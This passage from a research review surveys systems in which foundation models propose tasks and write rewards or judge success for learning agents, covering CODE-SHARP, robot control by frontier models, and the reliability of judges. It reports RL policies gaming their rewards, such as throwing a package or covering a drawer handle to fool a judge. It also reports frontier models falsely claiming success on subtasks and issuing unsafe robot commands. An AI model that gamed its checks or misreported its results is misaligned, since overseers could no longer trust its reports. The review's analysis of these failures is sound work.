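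The median makes CODE-SHARP's overall lead look larger than it is. With 22 achievements, the median depends only on the two in the middle of the ranking, which for CODE-SHARP were the iron sword and the iron pickaxe. The paper's claim of a sixfold improvement compares medians, but CODE-SHARP's mean is only about 1.7 times that of either baseline. Its agent also did worse than ELLM's at several simple tasks. It defeated a zombie in 13.5% of episodes, compared with 97.3% for ELLM's, and never slept and woke up, which ELLM's agent did 85% of the time. The results support the claim about long chains of tasks, but CODE-SHARP doesn't cover everything in the game.

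#### XLand-MiniGrid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a grid world whose rules can change from one episode to the next. In one example, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns the pair into a red circle. Some rules are traps that use up an object the agent needs. The agent has six actions, including turning, moving forward and picking things up, and it can carry only one object at a time.

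Bornemann and colleagues' version of the game had three rooms and two locked doors, and they defined 20 achievements for it: picking up each of 18 objects and opening each door. CODE-SHARP's agent picked up the red key in 37% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for ELLM. The game makes this key by one of 18 rules, drawn at random, and the skill program calls a different prerequisite for each rule.

Some of CODE-SHARP's advantage in this comparison probably comes from step-by-step directions rather than from how well its agent learned. Its skill programs keep running during the evaluation and can read the current episode's rules from the game's internal state, so the name of the active skill identifies the object the policy should fetch next. ELLM's agent receives only the name of the achievement.

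#### AI2-THOR

*AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) is a simulator of household rooms with nearly photo-realistic images. Its design centers on objects whose state can change, such as a microwave that opens or a loaf that the agent can slice. The agent issues commands such as MoveAhead and PickupObject, and after each one the simulator returns an image and the current state of every object.

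The simulator's source code was too long for the foundation model's prompt, so CODE-SHARP worked from a description of one kitchen's initial state. Bornemann and colleagues wrote 98 achievements before running any of the methods and grouped them by how many interactions each requires.

| Interactions required | Achievements | CODE-SHARP | Flat programs | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 90.3% | 89.3% | 61.1% | 34.2% |
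| 2 | 37 | 48.5% | 31.4% | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 23 | 34.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Nested programs make almost no difference when a task has one step, but their advantage over flat programs grows as tasks get longer, as the argument for building on earlier skills predicts. Of the six achievements that needed four or more interactions, CODE-SHARP sometimes completed two, including frying a sliced potato in 16.7% of episodes, and no other method completed any. These figures are rough because they come from only three runs.

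### What the flat programs test

CODE-SHARP tests the effect of nesting by comparing its nested programs with flat ones. For each skill in the archive, the foundation model received the name, description and success condition and wrote a flat program that lists every step in order. The same trained policy then followed either the nested program or the flat one, with the same success condition, so neither the agent's abilities nor the definition of success can explain the gap.

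Two explanations remain. A fixed sequence can't adapt when something goes wrong, such as when the agent has used its last wood on a table and needs to go back for more. The model also made more mistakes when writing out a long sequence than when naming only the immediate requirements. Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation combines these two effects. They could isolate the lack of adaptation by having a script expand each nested program into a correct flat list, which would remove the writing errors.

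The ablation also doesn't show how well an agent would learn from flat programs, because the policy had already trained on the nested ones. OMNI's results suggest that such an agent would learn less, since OMNI also rewards fixed sequences and its agent never progressed beyond stone tools. But OMNI differs from CODE-SHARP in other ways too.

### Planning backwards from a goal

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also links skills through their prerequisites, but it starts from a goal that a person supplies. GPT-5 reads the game's manual and proposes skills, listing what each one requires, produces and uses up. A conventional planning algorithm works backwards from the goal to find a sequence of skills that reaches it. The system then trains the skills in that order, moving on from each one when its success rate reaches 30%.

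SCALAR checks the language model's assumptions against what the agent does. When the agent first succeeds at a new skill, GPT-5 reviews ten successful attempts and corrects the skill's requirements. It had estimated that an agent needs 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before going for a diamond, but 9, 5 and 1 are enough. It had also missed that eating a plant requires surviving for about 600 steps while the plant ripens.

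After a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, SCALAR's agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, averaged over five runs. The best of six standard agents did so in 46.9%. Those agents received rewards for every achievement, so they spent much of their practice on things that don't lead to diamonds. Without the review of successful attempts, SCALAR's rate dropped to 67.3%. In the full game, its agent reached the third level, the Gnomish Mines, in 9.1% of episodes, and the standard agents never did.

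With its focus on one goal, SCALAR's agent entered the dungeon less often than the best standard agent (58.4% of episodes against 96.5%). Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of fighting practice, because no skill on the path to the dungeon requires killing zombies. SCALAR also follows its skills in a fixed order, whereas CODE-SHARP chooses the active skill at every step.

The two approaches can be combined. Bornemann and colleagues took the agents from their Craftax-Classic runs and trained them for another 200 million steps on the diamond skill and its prerequisites, which raised their success rate to 63.2%. They compare this with 45% for a version of SCALAR that has the same type of network and was trained for a billion steps, but SCALAR reached 88.2% with a simpler network. So the comparison shows that skills learned without a goal are a useful starting point for pursuing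 one, but it doesn't show that CODE-SHARP is the better way to get diamonds.

### What CODE-SHARP still needs

Like other systems that write rewards as code, CODE-SHARP needs named variables that the code can check. It gets the names from the game's source code or, as in AI2-THOR, from a structured description of the initial state.

CODE-SHARP also relies on the foundation model's prior knowledge of similar worlds. Bornemann and colleagues repeated the Craftax-Classic experiment without the source code, giving Qwen3.5-27B only the game's state variables and a list of what exists in the game. The mean success rate was 62.3%, compared with 73.3% with the code, and the median hardly changed. But CODE-SHARP never produced a working skill for making iron tools or mining diamonds. The model had used recipes from Minecraft, which differ from those in Craftax.

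GPT-5 made similar mistakes in SCALAR but could correct them by reading records of the agent's attempts. CODE-SHARP's prompts include success rates and failed proposals but no record of what the agent did, so the model has little information for correcting a wrong recipe. Even SCALAR's corrections have mostly been to quantities, and the model's basic assumptions about the game, that wood leads to tools and tools lead to mining, were already correct. Zabounidis and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their method would work in a world where the model's basic assumptions are wrong.

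## The case for doing without a separate agent

CODE-SHARP and SCALAR both use a foundation model that already contains a lot of information about tools and ores to train a small network that starts with none. Some researchers think training a separate network is unnecessary, because a foundation model that can identify what an agent should do next may also be able to do it.

The argument for doing without a separate agent has two versions. In one, the foundation model acts with its weights fixed, so it needs no reward for training. In the other, reinforcement learning trains the foundation model itself, which proposes tasks and learns from its attempts at them.

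### Writing skills instead of training them

*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues, is the best-known early example of a foundation model acting for itself. In this system, GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing programs:

1. GPT-4 reads the player's inventory, surroundings and past successes and failures, then proposes the next task.
2. It writes a program for the task, with the most relevant programs from its library as examples.
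3. The game runs the program and returns any error messages, along with what changed in the world.
4. Another call to GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded. If it didn't, GPT-4 revises the program.
5. A program that works goes into the library, where later programs can call it.

Voyager adds skills without changing GPT-4's weights. A new skill takes a few calls to the model, while a reinforcement learning agent might need millions of steps. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier prompted agents. But its programs relied on ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 could control movement.

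### Commanding a robot directly

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control two simulated robot arms. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the arms, and replied with a target position, angle and opening for one or both grippers. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements, and the next observation included how far each gripper had landed from its target. The model had up to 100 turns per attempt. It received no robot training for the test and wasn't given depth information or the exact positions of objects.

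The test covered all 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, with 50 attempts at each. Astra had a higher average success rate than any of the 40 public policies on the leaderboard, all of which were pretrained for robot control. The best of these policies was DM0.5.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
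| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra did well when the hard part was understanding the request. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no public policy managed more than 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best policy, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Astra's prompt described each task and how the benchmark scores it, and the other policies never received that information.

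Success depended heavily on the model. With the same prompts and controls, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. *VIA* (2026) reports a similar trend with a different interface, in which the model positions a virtual gripper in a 3D view before the robot moves. Success rose from 38% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with Astra. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence that the next model will fail.

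The September result is also out of date. Dong and colleagues report that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo reached 82% when another team allowed it up to ten times as many steps, largely because it detected failed actions and retried them. By 1 December, systems built around general-purpose models held the top ten places on the leaderboard, which now excludes the open-ended tasks. The best had a success rate of 88%, compared with 43% for the best policy trained on robot data. Some of that lead may come from solution guides and fixed target coordinates, which the RoboDojo team found in the prompts of top entries.

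These models still leave part of the control to other software. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), frontier models succeeded in 20% of attempts when they set joint movements directly. They did much better when they chose a point in space and a conventional solver calculated the joint movements.

### Knowing when a task is done

An agent that doesn't train needs no reward, but it still has to recognise success, or it will stop too early. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboARCade*, measured how often models get this wrong. Their benchmark has 22 long simulated tasks, such as setting up a laboratory machine, each divided into subtasks. Using the VIA interface, Astra completed 49.8% of subtasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 43.6%. Astra wrongly claimed success on 24% of the subtasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 on 39%.

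When the models failed, they had mostly chosen a poor way to grasp or move an object, or chosen a good one and missed by a few millimetres. They rarely misunderstood the scene. Astra's average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0% after it read a record of one successful attempt. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite on RoboDojo, where a demonstration lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% if it was in text. One difference is that the RoboARCade example recorded an agent's own commands and images in the format Astra used, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

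A mistake on a physical robot can do lasting damage. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which broke equipment. A learner that practises in a simulator can make its worst mistakes there.

### Exploring unfamiliar games

The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Robot tasks come with an instruction, so the games test more directly whether a foundation model can explore without a separate learner. At launch, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%.

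By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These results weaken the argument that only a trained learner can cope with an unfamiliar world. But the games pause until the player moves and require no fine motor control, so they don't test what was hardest for models on robots.

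### One model as proposer and learner

In *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model invents programming puzzles, solves them, and trains on the results of both. It uses no puzzles written by people.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code, so the system can check every answer exactly. The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

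The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver tries a puzzle eight times and gets it right twice. Its solve rate is 25%, so the proposer earns 0.75. If the solver gets it right six times, the proposer earns 0.25. The proposer earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right.

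The formula might seem to favour puzzles that are almost impossible, since a solve rate of 1% would earn 0.99. But the system estimates the rate from a few attempts, and a very hard puzzle usually produces no correct answers at all. If the true solve rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts per puzzle, the proposer's expected reward is about 0.65 when the solver's true success rate is 25%, and only 0.29 when it is 5%. The reward peaks at a success rate of about 26%. The number of attempts therefore determines how hard a puzzle should be to earn the proposer the highest reward, and more attempts would push the proposer towards harder puzzles.

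This reward measures how difficult a puzzle is now, not whether practice helps. If a program outputs one of four numbers in a pattern too complicated for the solver to work out, guessing gives a solve rate of 25%. The puzzle then keeps getting a high reward while the solver learns nothing. A measure of learning progress would be zero on such a puzzle.

The method worked well on models with a few billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter coding model improved by about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics benchmarks, although it had trained only on code puzzles. The method depends on the interpreter, and few tasks outside programming and mathematics have an equivalent.

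Web browsing has no built-in check of whether a task succeeded, so *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator* (2024), by Yifei Zhou, Qianlan Yang and colleagues, uses a judge. A foundation model proposes tasks that a user might want done, based on information about a website such as its name or screenshots. The agent, a second model that can read images, tries to complete them by clicking and typing. The judge looks at the final screenshots and the agent's answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent then trains on its successful attempts. It improved on tasks written by people, including tasks on websites it hadn't practised on.

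This system combines fewer roles in one model than Absolute Zero does, because the proposer and judge are separate from the model being trained. It also brings back the risk that the agent will learn to do things the judge wrongly rewards. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA has the same structure, but takes place in a game instead of on websites.

In 2026, Dong and colleagues extended this kind of training to robots with PEAR, which uses reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter general-purpose model to operate a robot. They consider the approach promising but early, partly because learning new tasks can erase the model's existing abilities.

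A model can also propose its own tasks without any training, but the one detailed account is discouraging. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, a folder of files, a memory and an instruction to be curious. It solved the tasks it set itself but chose them badly. When given no task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs to check for square numbers, all common exercises in its training text. It sometimes repeated a task because it hadn't recorded finishing it. Nachkov and colleagues think training could fix this, and the behavior of such a small model is weak evidence of what Fable 5.2 would choose.

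### Where untrained models have failed

The strongest evidence against relying on pretraining alone comes from video games. The SIMA Team took two Gemini models from 2025 that hadn't been trained on gameplay and tested them in SIMA 2's ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2, a Flash-Lite model trained on gameplay, came close to human performance. The SIMA Team concluded that the ability to act in such worlds doesn't emerge from pretraining on text and images.

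That conclusion may no longer hold, because although GPT-5.5's results on RoboDojo would have supported it, Astra's would not. No one seems to have published a test of Gemini 4 or another current model in the same games. However, some of the tasks allow only a few seconds, so a model that reasons well but slowly could still fail them.

Bornemann's team ran a similar comparison in the full version of Craftax. On four long benchmark tasks, a language model prompted to reason and act scored 6.7, while the agent trained with CODE-SHARP scored 50.5. The prompted model had access to the game's source code. The CODE-SHARP agent also had help from a foundation model, which wrote a plan in code that specified which skills to use and when. The result therefore supports having a foundation model plan and a trained network choose the moves. The prompted agent may have run on a Qwen model, as CODE-SHARP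 did in the main experiments, in which case a current frontier model might do much better.

#### Training a model to operate a humanoid

*HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training adds when a foundation model controls a whole body. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, operates a humanoid robot one call at a time. It can select a point in the camera image to get its 3D position, or set the robot's posture, hands, walking and gaze. A separate learned controller keeps the robot balanced and carries out each command.

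Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that solved five basic tasks in simulation, such as carrying a box and opening a door. The team recorded 500 successful attempts at each task and trained Qwen to imitate them. They then tested Qwen on six tasks from the SIMPLE benchmark.

| Model and training | Success on SIMPLE |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, untrained | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, basic tasks only | 51.1% |
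| Qwen3.8-27B, basic tasks and 5 examples per SIMPLE task | 95.0% |

Training the smaller model improved its performance far more than replacing it with a much larger one did. The trained model also succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts to carry a box with a physical robot, without having trained on any real images. But Lu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra or Fable would do without this training.

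HITCH and SIMA 2 don't clearly support either side. Both show large gains from training, which counts against using a model without further training. But they train the foundation model itself rather than a small learner that starts from scratch, and HITCH does so by imitation, with no reward. Such training can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Lu and colleagues added ten examples per SIMPLE task to the basic training, success on a different humanoid benchmark fell from 42.5% to 28.8%. SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics benchmark and 20% lower on a science one, in relative terms.

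### What each action costs

A small learner's main advantages are speed and price. CODE-SHARP's longest run took two billion steps in about three days, or roughly 7,700 actions per second across many parallel games, including training. Foundation models are slower by many orders of magnitude. Dong and colleagues cite an evaluation on RoboDojo in which Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion.

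Most simulators hide this delay by pausing while the model runs. In one set of 54 tasks with moving objects, Astra solved 23 with the simulation paused and 17 in real time. Smaller models shorten the delay. On the physical humanoid, HITCH's model took only about 12 seconds of a one-minute carrying task.

Every attempt also adds to the cost. In RoboARCade, a trial with Astra cost $13.89 using plain camera and depth images and $31.84 using the VIA interface, which raised the share of completed subtasks by only 1.5 points. With Fable 5.1, a trial cost $33.16 and $55.50, respectively.

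Training a model costs money once and can make each later use cheaper. If training costs $C$, a task costs $c_d$ with an untrained frontier model and $c_t$ with a trained one, and both do equally well, training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{c_d - c_t}$$

tasks. Dong and colleagues give figures for ZAP, a trained 27-billion-parameter model that matched Astra's 96.7% success rate on a set of real robot tasks. ZAP cost $0.29 per task and Astra cost $4.87. ZAP's training cost isn't part of that comparison, but PEAR, a model of the same size, took about 50,000 GPU-hours to train. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would be $100,000, and training would pay for itself after about 22,000 tasks. A small game-playing network costs far less to train and run, so it would break even much sooner.

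None of these experiments settles whether a separate learner is worth having. A fair test would compare two uses of the same current model, such as Fable 5.2, on the same tasks. In one, the model would act directly, with retries and a library of saved programs. In the other, it would propose tasks and write rewards for a small learner, as in CODE-SHARP. Both would have the same information about the environment and the same total budget for model calls, training and failed attempts. The environment would keep running while the model generates its output.

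The test would also need to vary how often each task comes up. A language model that acts directly has an obvious advantage on a task that comes up ten times, because there is no separate agent to train. If it also performed better on a task repeated a million times, there would be little reason to have it generate rewards for a separate agent.

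## Do generated rewards measure the intended task?

A generated reward can fail in three ways. The task may be impossible, such as opening a drawer whose handle is out of the robot's reach. The success check may measure something other than the task, such as whether the robot's hand is on the handle. Or the reward may be roughly right but exploitable, like the handle reward that gave the learner more for hovering than for opening the drawer.

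The three faults look different in a training log.

| Fault | Reward during training | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Rises if partial progress earns points | Stays at zero |
| Check measures something else | Rises | Rises |
| Learner exploits the reward | Rises | Stays low, if the check is right |

A wrong success check is the hardest fault to notice because the log looks like that of a successful run. Impossible tasks and exploited rewards show up as failures, but they can look like each other, or like a possible task that needs more practice.

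A reward program measures its variables exactly, so it tends to fail when they are the wrong variables for the task. A judge's score is based on the instruction itself, and errors tend to come from misinterpreted observations.

### Tasks that run but go wrong

*GenSim* (2023) has GPT-4 write simulated robot tasks as code. The system checks that the code is valid and runs, then that executing it produces demonstrations in which the robot achieves each subgoal. Finally, a language model votes on the task three times. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) distinguishes three things that such checks can test: whether the generated world runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what the designers intended.

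Even when a program runs, the robot often fails to solve the task it contains. GenSim2, the successor to GenSim, reports that 94% of basic tasks ran without errors but the robot solved only 78%. The corresponding figures for *RoboGen* (2023) were 94% and 58%. RoboGen also has a language model invent tasks, such as closing a laptop or packing a suitcase. It then builds the scene and learns each step by motion planning or reinforcement learning.

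However, an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. *FactorSim* (2024), another system that generates tasks as code, reports that its test agent often failed a valid task, filling a container with balls, because the balls rolled out of its view. Similarly, OMNI-EPIC's record of failed tasks doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from those that needed more than two million training steps. The proposer may therefore avoid a whole family of tasks that the robot could have learned.

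For some tasks, a program can verify in advance that a solution exists. In generated navigation tasks, for example, it can check that the start and the destination lie on the same connected area of walkable floor. Folding a cloth has no equally simple test, so the usual evidence that such a task is possible is that some agent has done it.

An agent may solve a task other than the intended one. RoboGen finds objects for its scenes by comparing text descriptions, but objects with similar descriptions can be very different. If the task is to pack a folded shirt and the search returns a shirt on a mannequin, the scene loads normally but the task has changed. RoboGen therefore uses one model to describe an image of each object and GPT-4 to decide whether the object suits the task.

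*GenSim*'s appendix describes similar mismatches between instructions and tasks. In one, the robot is supposed to lift a ball over a wall with a spatula and drop it into a container, but the generated task doesn't properly connect the spatula to the lifting. The robot could pass a check on the ball's final position without using the spatula. In *FactorSim*, people had to read through tasks that ran correctly to find out whether they matched their descriptions.

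More training doesn't help when the check is wrong, as it was for pushing two cubes together in Zhao's robot-arm experiments. If the check accepts the wrong behaviour, nothing directs the search towards better behaviour.

### RDA: adding a judge to reward code

A check on the outcome also doesn't measure how the agent achieved it. In one task from HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoids, the humanoid has to move a package to a target. It learned to throw the package when trained with a reward from Eureka, which revises its reward code using only numerical feedback. The benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target.

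Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, kept Eureka's reward code but added a judge that looks at the resulting behaviour. Their system, RDA, works like this:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at an image of the scene, and splits the task into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum with components for the subtasks.
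3. Each program trains a policy. The system records videos of the policy's attempts, along with the value of every reward component.
4. GPT-5 examines the images and the reward values and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation.
5. The program with the highest average score wins. GPT-5 can reword a subtask that led to unintended behaviour, and it then writes new versions of the winning program.

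The package task shows what the explanations add. The instruction was to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push it. In an early round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and walked forwards, which gave a success rate of 100%. GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face" at 0.5, pointing to the robot's posture and to low readings for hand contact. It then changed the reward for moving the box to

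$$r_{\text{forward}} = \text{clip}\big(v \cdot \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}}),\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where $v$ is the earlier reward for forward motion and each $c$ measures one hand's contact with the box. If either hand is off the box, the minimum is zero and pushing earns nothing. A success rate of 100% would have given Eureka no reason to make this change.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka using the same model, instructions, training settings and computing budget. They ran each of 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench three times. They measured success with the benchmark's own check. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each policy from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

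| | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two systems performed similarly on the short tabletop tasks, where there are few ways to reach the goal. On the whole-body tasks, the judge had little effect on whether the robot succeeded but a large effect on how it carried out the task.

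In an ablation on two tasks, Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Most of the gain came from adding the judge's analysis of the behaviour, which raised alignment to 0.82. Adding subtasks raised it only to 0.84 but increased success from 0.83 to 1.0.

The size of that gain is less certain, because no people rated the videos. RDA chose its rewards using one OpenAI model's ratings of how well the behaviour followed the instruction, and another OpenAI model then graded the result on nearly the same question. Any mistake the two models share would favour RDA. The difference between pushing a package and throwing it is real, but a score of 0.70 may not mean that people would be 70% satisfied.

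### What a judge can't see

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* independently tests RDA by comparing six published methods with equal amounts of policy training. It finds RDA's results less consistent on HumanoidBench and on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as bathing a patient. Two of the researchers also watched videos of trained policies and rated how fully each one completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but less so on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26).

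Part of the reason is that videos don't show everything that matters. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The video shows only one arm touching another. In other clips, the camera angle hid the outcome, but the judge scored them anyway until people noticed and rendered the videos again.

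But the benchmark can also be wrong. Simple scripts can hack HumanoidBench's rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the maximum reward on those tasks, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A low correlation between people's judgments and the benchmark therefore shows that at least one of them is a poor guide, but it doesn't show which one.

Giving the judge measurements as well as images should help it assess force and speed. The same researchers built two improved versions of RDA that show the judge the simulator's state. They differ only in whether they rank candidate rewards by the judge's score or by the benchmark's reference reward. Across 21 tasks, the version that used the reference reward came first overall, and the version that used the judge came second, ahead of all the published methods. The benchmark's score also decided this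 ranking, which favored the version that used the reference reward, so the judge version's close second place is a good result. However, showing the judge the simulator's state brings back the named variables that judges were supposed to make unnecessary.

### How often "success" means success

*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) measured a judge's mistakes on physical robots. In its system, SOAR, five robot arms practise tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. The judge is a model that reads images. It picks a feasible task from a list supplied by people, then decides from the final camera image whether the attempt succeeded.

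The team labelled 546 attempts by hand. The judge had a *recall* of 1.0, meaning it accepted every real success. But its *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes, was only 0.63. It judged 79% of attempts correctly. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about a third of the failures.

Precision depends on the learner as well as the judge. If the learner succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, then

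$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

A judge that accepts 90% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones can still accept more failures than successes if the agent rarely succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 100 of 2,000 attempts, the judge accepts 90 of the successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so 49% of the attempts it accepts are successes. Once the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, that share rises to about 95%.

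| Learner's real success rate | Precision with 5% of failures accepted | Precision with SOAR's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 5% | 49% | 14% |
| 20% | 82% | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |

The judge is therefore least reliable when the learner starts a new skill, which is when the learner depends on the judge most. At that stage, the learner has few real successes to learn from, and the judge gives the same reward to about as many failures.

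A judge's mistakes usually follow a pattern, which makes them more harmful than random errors. Suppose it accepts 60% of attempts in which the robot's hand covers the handle and hides the drawer. An agent that covers the handle every time earns an average reward of 0.60. An agent that tries to open the drawer and succeeds 5% of the time earns about 0.09. Trying to open the drawer doesn't earn more than covering the handle until it succeeds about 65% of the time, and an agent that has settled on covering the handle may never reach that rate.

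The same mistakes can mislead a system that chooses tasks by learning progress. If an agent never opens the drawer but learns a pose that raises the judge's false acceptances from 5% to 10%, its measured success rate rises by five percentage points. That increase would meet CODE-SHARP's threshold for a learnable task if CODE-SHARP used a judge instead of code. The false skill would enter the archive, and later tasks could build on it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes this compounding, in which a change may exploit the evaluator that selects it and then becomes part of the environment for the next round.

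Asking several judges can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges like the one above make independent errors, a majority vote raises precision from 49% to 88% at a 5% success rate. If all three make the same errors, for example because of a hidden drawer, precision stays at 49%. Three votes from one model, as in GenSim, are probably closer to the second case.

### Why errors hurt some learners more

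SOAR raised the robots' average success rate from 28% to 57% across ten scenes, despite its judge's mistakes. The robots started with some skill, so the worst rows of the table don't apply to them. Their training also made little use of the judge's verdict. SOAR uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Its policy learns from each recorded attempt how to reach a goal image, which the system picks from later in the same recording. If the robot drops the block beside the bowl and the judge wrongly calls it a success, the recording is still a correct example of how to move a block beside a bowl.

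Zhou and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the task descriptions, so any attempt wrongly labelled a success trained it on the wrong behaviour. Using data from the same scene, this policy averaged a 32% success rate on six tasks, compared with 58% for SOAR's usual policy. With data from all ten scenes, its success rate fell to 28%, while the usual policy's rose to 65%. Wrong labels are one likely cause of the gap, though this policy also had more trouble recognising unfamiliar objects.

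Reinforcement learning has no such protection, because the judge's verdict is the reward. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot policy inside a model that predicts video of what each action would do, and compared two judges. One was an off-the-shelf model that answered whether a video showed the task completed. The other was the same kind of model with a small added network, trained on labelled successes and failures, that gave a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the policy's success rates on four groups of tasks before reinforcement learning and after training with each judge.

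| | Goals | Objects | Spatial | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 74.2% | 84.2% | 57.0% |
| Off-the-shelf judge | 79.8% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 44.6% |
| Judge trained on labels | 86.4% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 57.8% |

Training with the off-the-shelf judge made the policy worse on three of the four groups. The trained judge improved it on all four, though only slightly on long tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained judge did better because it judged better or because it gave finer scores, since the off-the-shelf judge could answer only yes or no.

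The trained judge's labels came from expert demonstrations and the simulator's success checks, so it still depended on a ground-truth metric. The team could then use it to judge predicted videos, which have no such checks. A task that a proposer has just invented may have no labels to train a judge on.

Making the judge stricter takes fewer resources, but it hurts agents that are just starting to learn. Raising the acceptance threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the trained judge's precision from 0.87 to 0.90 but cut its recall from 0.93 to 0.64. At the higher threshold, an agent with very few real successes would get no reward for about a third of them. These figures are also rough, because they appear to come from a test of only about 40 videos.

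### Checking from outside the loop

The usual remedy for all these problems is to evaluate the result with a measure that wasn't used in training. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes the verification that decides which changes a system keeps from the evaluation that shows whether the system improved, and argues that passing verification doesn't establish improvement. SIMA 2's fixed-task experiment in ASKA lacked this separation because it used the same rubric to produce the training scores and to measure the gain.

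A separate evaluator still needs a definition of success. *VeriEvolve* (2026) builds evaluators for software agents without access to the benchmark's own verifier, but then uses that verifier to decide which evaluators to accept. It finds that related systems also rely on a benchmark, a formal proof checker, known answers or human judgment. People often have to write these checks. For one benchmark of software tasks, experts spent several hours on each task and its verifier. At that rate, an archive of 200 invented tasks would take months of work. A separate evaluator also loses its independence if the team keeps choosing the version of the system that it scores highest.

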